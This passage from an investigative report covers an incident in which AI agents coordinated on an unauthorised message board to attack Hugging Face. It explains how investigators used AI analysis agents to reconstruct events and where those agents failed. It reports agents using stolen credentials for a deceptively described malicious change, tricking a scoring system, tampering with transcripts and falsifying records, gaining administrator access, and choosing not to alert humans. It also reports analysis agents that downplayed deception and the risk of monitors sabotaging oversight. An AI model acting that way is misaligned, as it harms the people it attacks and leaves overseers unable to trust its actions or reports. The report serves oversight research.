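4. The investigators read these documents and checked what they could by hand.

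Four of the twelve sweeps covered the attack itself, attacks on other targets along the way, communication outside the main board, and attempts to delete or edit messages. Three covered joint projects, team structures, and help that agents gave each other with no clear benefit to the helper. The other five looked for agents deceiving people, evading security checks, tampering with transcripts, manipulating written reasoning, or trying to alert a human.

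Rare behaviours were the easiest to check because a person could read every hit. The sweep for alerting humans returned ten hits, and the team judged that between three and six were real. In each of those, an agent considered reporting what was happening but didn't. Another sweep linked 700 agents to the attack. Nobody could read all the evidence for those, so the count depends on how accurately the model applied the label.

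The finding about the agents' motives is tentative. An analysis agent tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues think the two motives are often hard to separate, and they did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

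In another analysis, a model sorted messages into 56 kinds of work. The investigators found that it was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to alter transcripts, so they merged the two groups in their charts. Merging them loses detail but avoids separate figures that would look more precise than they were.

The investigators read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves. Analysis agents had usually picked the transcript passages, so the investigators could miss anything the agents had passed over, but they also read some passages at random.

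OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model access, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided this access for free.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

The investigators could use the message board to check for missing transcripts. If they had a transcript from every agent involved, each message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that posted it. They could sample messages and look for the matching transcripts.

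On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages, excluding file fragments, and an analysis agent searched the 285 transcripts for the writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely and found the writers of six in total. The agent's failure to find a message's writer therefore didn't prove that the writer's transcript was missing.

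Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale. It sampled 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

These early transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search, looking for the message board's address in ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. This found 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300.

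The team then drew another 100 messages and told the analysis agent to search every transcript exhaustively, trying new methods if the first ones failed:

| Result for 100 messages in the final set | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

In most of the six intermediate cases, the transcript ended too early or lost some activity when the agent's computing environment was reset. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate that resets lost 3% to 4% of the activity is consistent with this.

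With 99 of 100 messages matched to an agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. For the 93 exact matches, the interval is about 86% to 97%. Even at the low end of both ranges, the final set was far better than the early one.

The test can still miss some gaps. An agent that posted three messages among 63,000 would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 100, even if what it did was important. The test also covers only one message board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the software store, but agents also exchanged files on outside services. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the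 messages but can't rule it out.

The transport department could run a similar test on the log of its own report by sampling sentences from the report and looking for the step that wrote each one. If it could find the step for only a third of the sentences, part of the log would probably be missing, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the surviving part that no agent had opened the Lindhaven evaluation.

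### Working out when things happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the limits on time and computing. To put 1,300 transcripts on one timeline, the investigators used moments when the real time happened to appear in a transcript, for example in a website's response.

They estimated the times between known timestamps by counting messages. Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 at its 200th message and 10:30 at its 260th. The 220th message is a third of the way between them, so the method would place it at 10:10. The estimate can be wrong when one action takes far longer than the others.

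The team tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of the estimates were within a minute and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These results somewhat overstate the accuracy of the estimates, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easy. The investigators expect errors of hours in some places where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The ten times the investigators had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

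Errors of this size hardly affect a chart of messages per hour, but they matter when deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. One agent appeared to have taken an action before the message board existed, while other agents took it only later. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the model had misclassified the action.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

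The language models that analyzed the logs wrote well over a thousand pages, which was shorter than the logs but still more than the investigators could read. The agents' reports were often difficult to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures, or of the final version of the sweep on security checks. They read the analysis from the sweep on other targets quickly.

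Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the team asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked, although it found some real conflicts between agents.

The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It argued that the attacking agent had approval from "the board", meaning the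 other agents on the message board, and might have believed that the project's owner had approved too. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the plan.

This bias matters most for conclusions about honesty. The search for deception of people found only a few weak examples, and Wijk and colleagues say it may have missed stronger ones. A model that describes deception too charitably would produce the same result even if deception were fairly common.

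The sweeps could also miss behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the team discovered only on its second-to-last day that agents had falsified some records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. The team then designed a sweep for falsified records, which led to at least 96 affected transcripts but missed several cases the investigators knew about.

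Cotra also says she was wrong at first to expect a handful of agents, little deliberate communication and an attempt to steal answers. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that until almost the end, the team was missing parts of the story it now considers central. He attributes the change largely to the more complete data available on the last visit. A report written after the first two visits would have left out the agent that coordinated much of the effort to trick the scoring system.

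The investigators also had trouble keeping track of their own work. They could see the data only on OpenAI's premises but wrote part of the report elsewhere. They admit that they lost track of which agent produced one piece of reasoning they describe, and that they no longer remember some of their early scans. These lapses are minor, but the same lack of traceability makes deep research reports hard to audit.

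### Would people have done better?

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written clearer, better-calibrated reports. But they say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident whose logs people could read themselves.

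Both judgements are plausible. Reading the transcripts once would have taken decades of work, and a large team of human readers would also have had trouble connecting events across 1,300 transcripts. But no group of people tried the same task, so the claim that people would have made fewer errors is the investigators' untested opinion.

Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the project a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI output that was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. He writes that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but still weren't easy to use for oversight. Each one could hold only a tiny fraction of the data in its context, and he suggests that they may also have had trouble getting useful analysis from their own sub-agents.

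He also thinks that this case was easier than future ones may be. The agents reasoned and wrote to each other in natural language, and they were not generally much more capable than people. The team had no strong reason to suspect that its analysis agents would sabotage the work, but it couldn't rule this out because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used for analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but aren't confident that they would have caught one.

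### The dispute over access

Critics of the arrangement objected first to its scope. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the questions needed its approval. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May and that they went further into its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either of these activities, or ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a broader pattern. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI says it wiped the software store, and had to accept its assurance that they were missing no critical step from the weeks before that date.

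The report states these limits, and the chosen dates cover the attack. The transcripts are consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on 13 July. The narrow scope therefore doesn't undermine the account of those days, but it doesn't establish how unusual they were.

Critics also question the investigation's independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond a general description of the terms. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the published one paraphrases many of them. Critics add that the investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents.

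The investigators took no payment apart from the free model use. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims. Outside readers can't verify the statement about redactions, but the investigators saw the unredacted material and would risk their reputations if the statement were false.

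The third complaint is that three people had too little time. OpenAI partly addressed this by inviting them back twice, but it didn't provide the fuller data right away. On 3 August, the team proposed a much broader dataset and offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying that the data would take substantial extra time to assemble. It provided most of what the team wanted only after the completeness test showed how much was missing. The test seems to have helped the investigators get better data as well as describe the data they had.

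Some readers also asked why the team hadn't used another company's models, which the report doesn't explain. The team couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish this much detail. Hall and Thompson call the investigators' report remarkably thorough. OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account and didn't check its claims. OpenAI's account drew partly on their findings, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

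### How far one case goes

The investigation is a single case, but that is enough to prove that certain failures happen in practice. A set of 285 long transcripts can seem large enough and still lack most of the relevant activity, and a capable model can invent differences between datasets or play down a deception.

The investigation can't show how often such failures happen. The incident had no answer key, so the only known errors are those the team caught. Nobody repeated the analysis with a different model, prompt or team. The conditions were also unusual, since few auditors have access to the original reasoning, hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing and nine of the developer's researchers to question.

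A later benchmark, *How good are slop-vestigators?*, allows comparisons of this kind by giving AI investigators the data from another incident, in which agents had used a message board on a wiki. The best models covered up to 51% of the findings on its scoring rubric. More capable models and models with more time did better. Coverage doesn't measure how many false findings a model adds, and false findings were one of the main problems in the Hugging Face case.

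The benchmark also found that OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. The difference remained when the experimenters altered the data to make the agents appear to be Anthropic's, which suggests that bias toward their own developer doesn't explain it.
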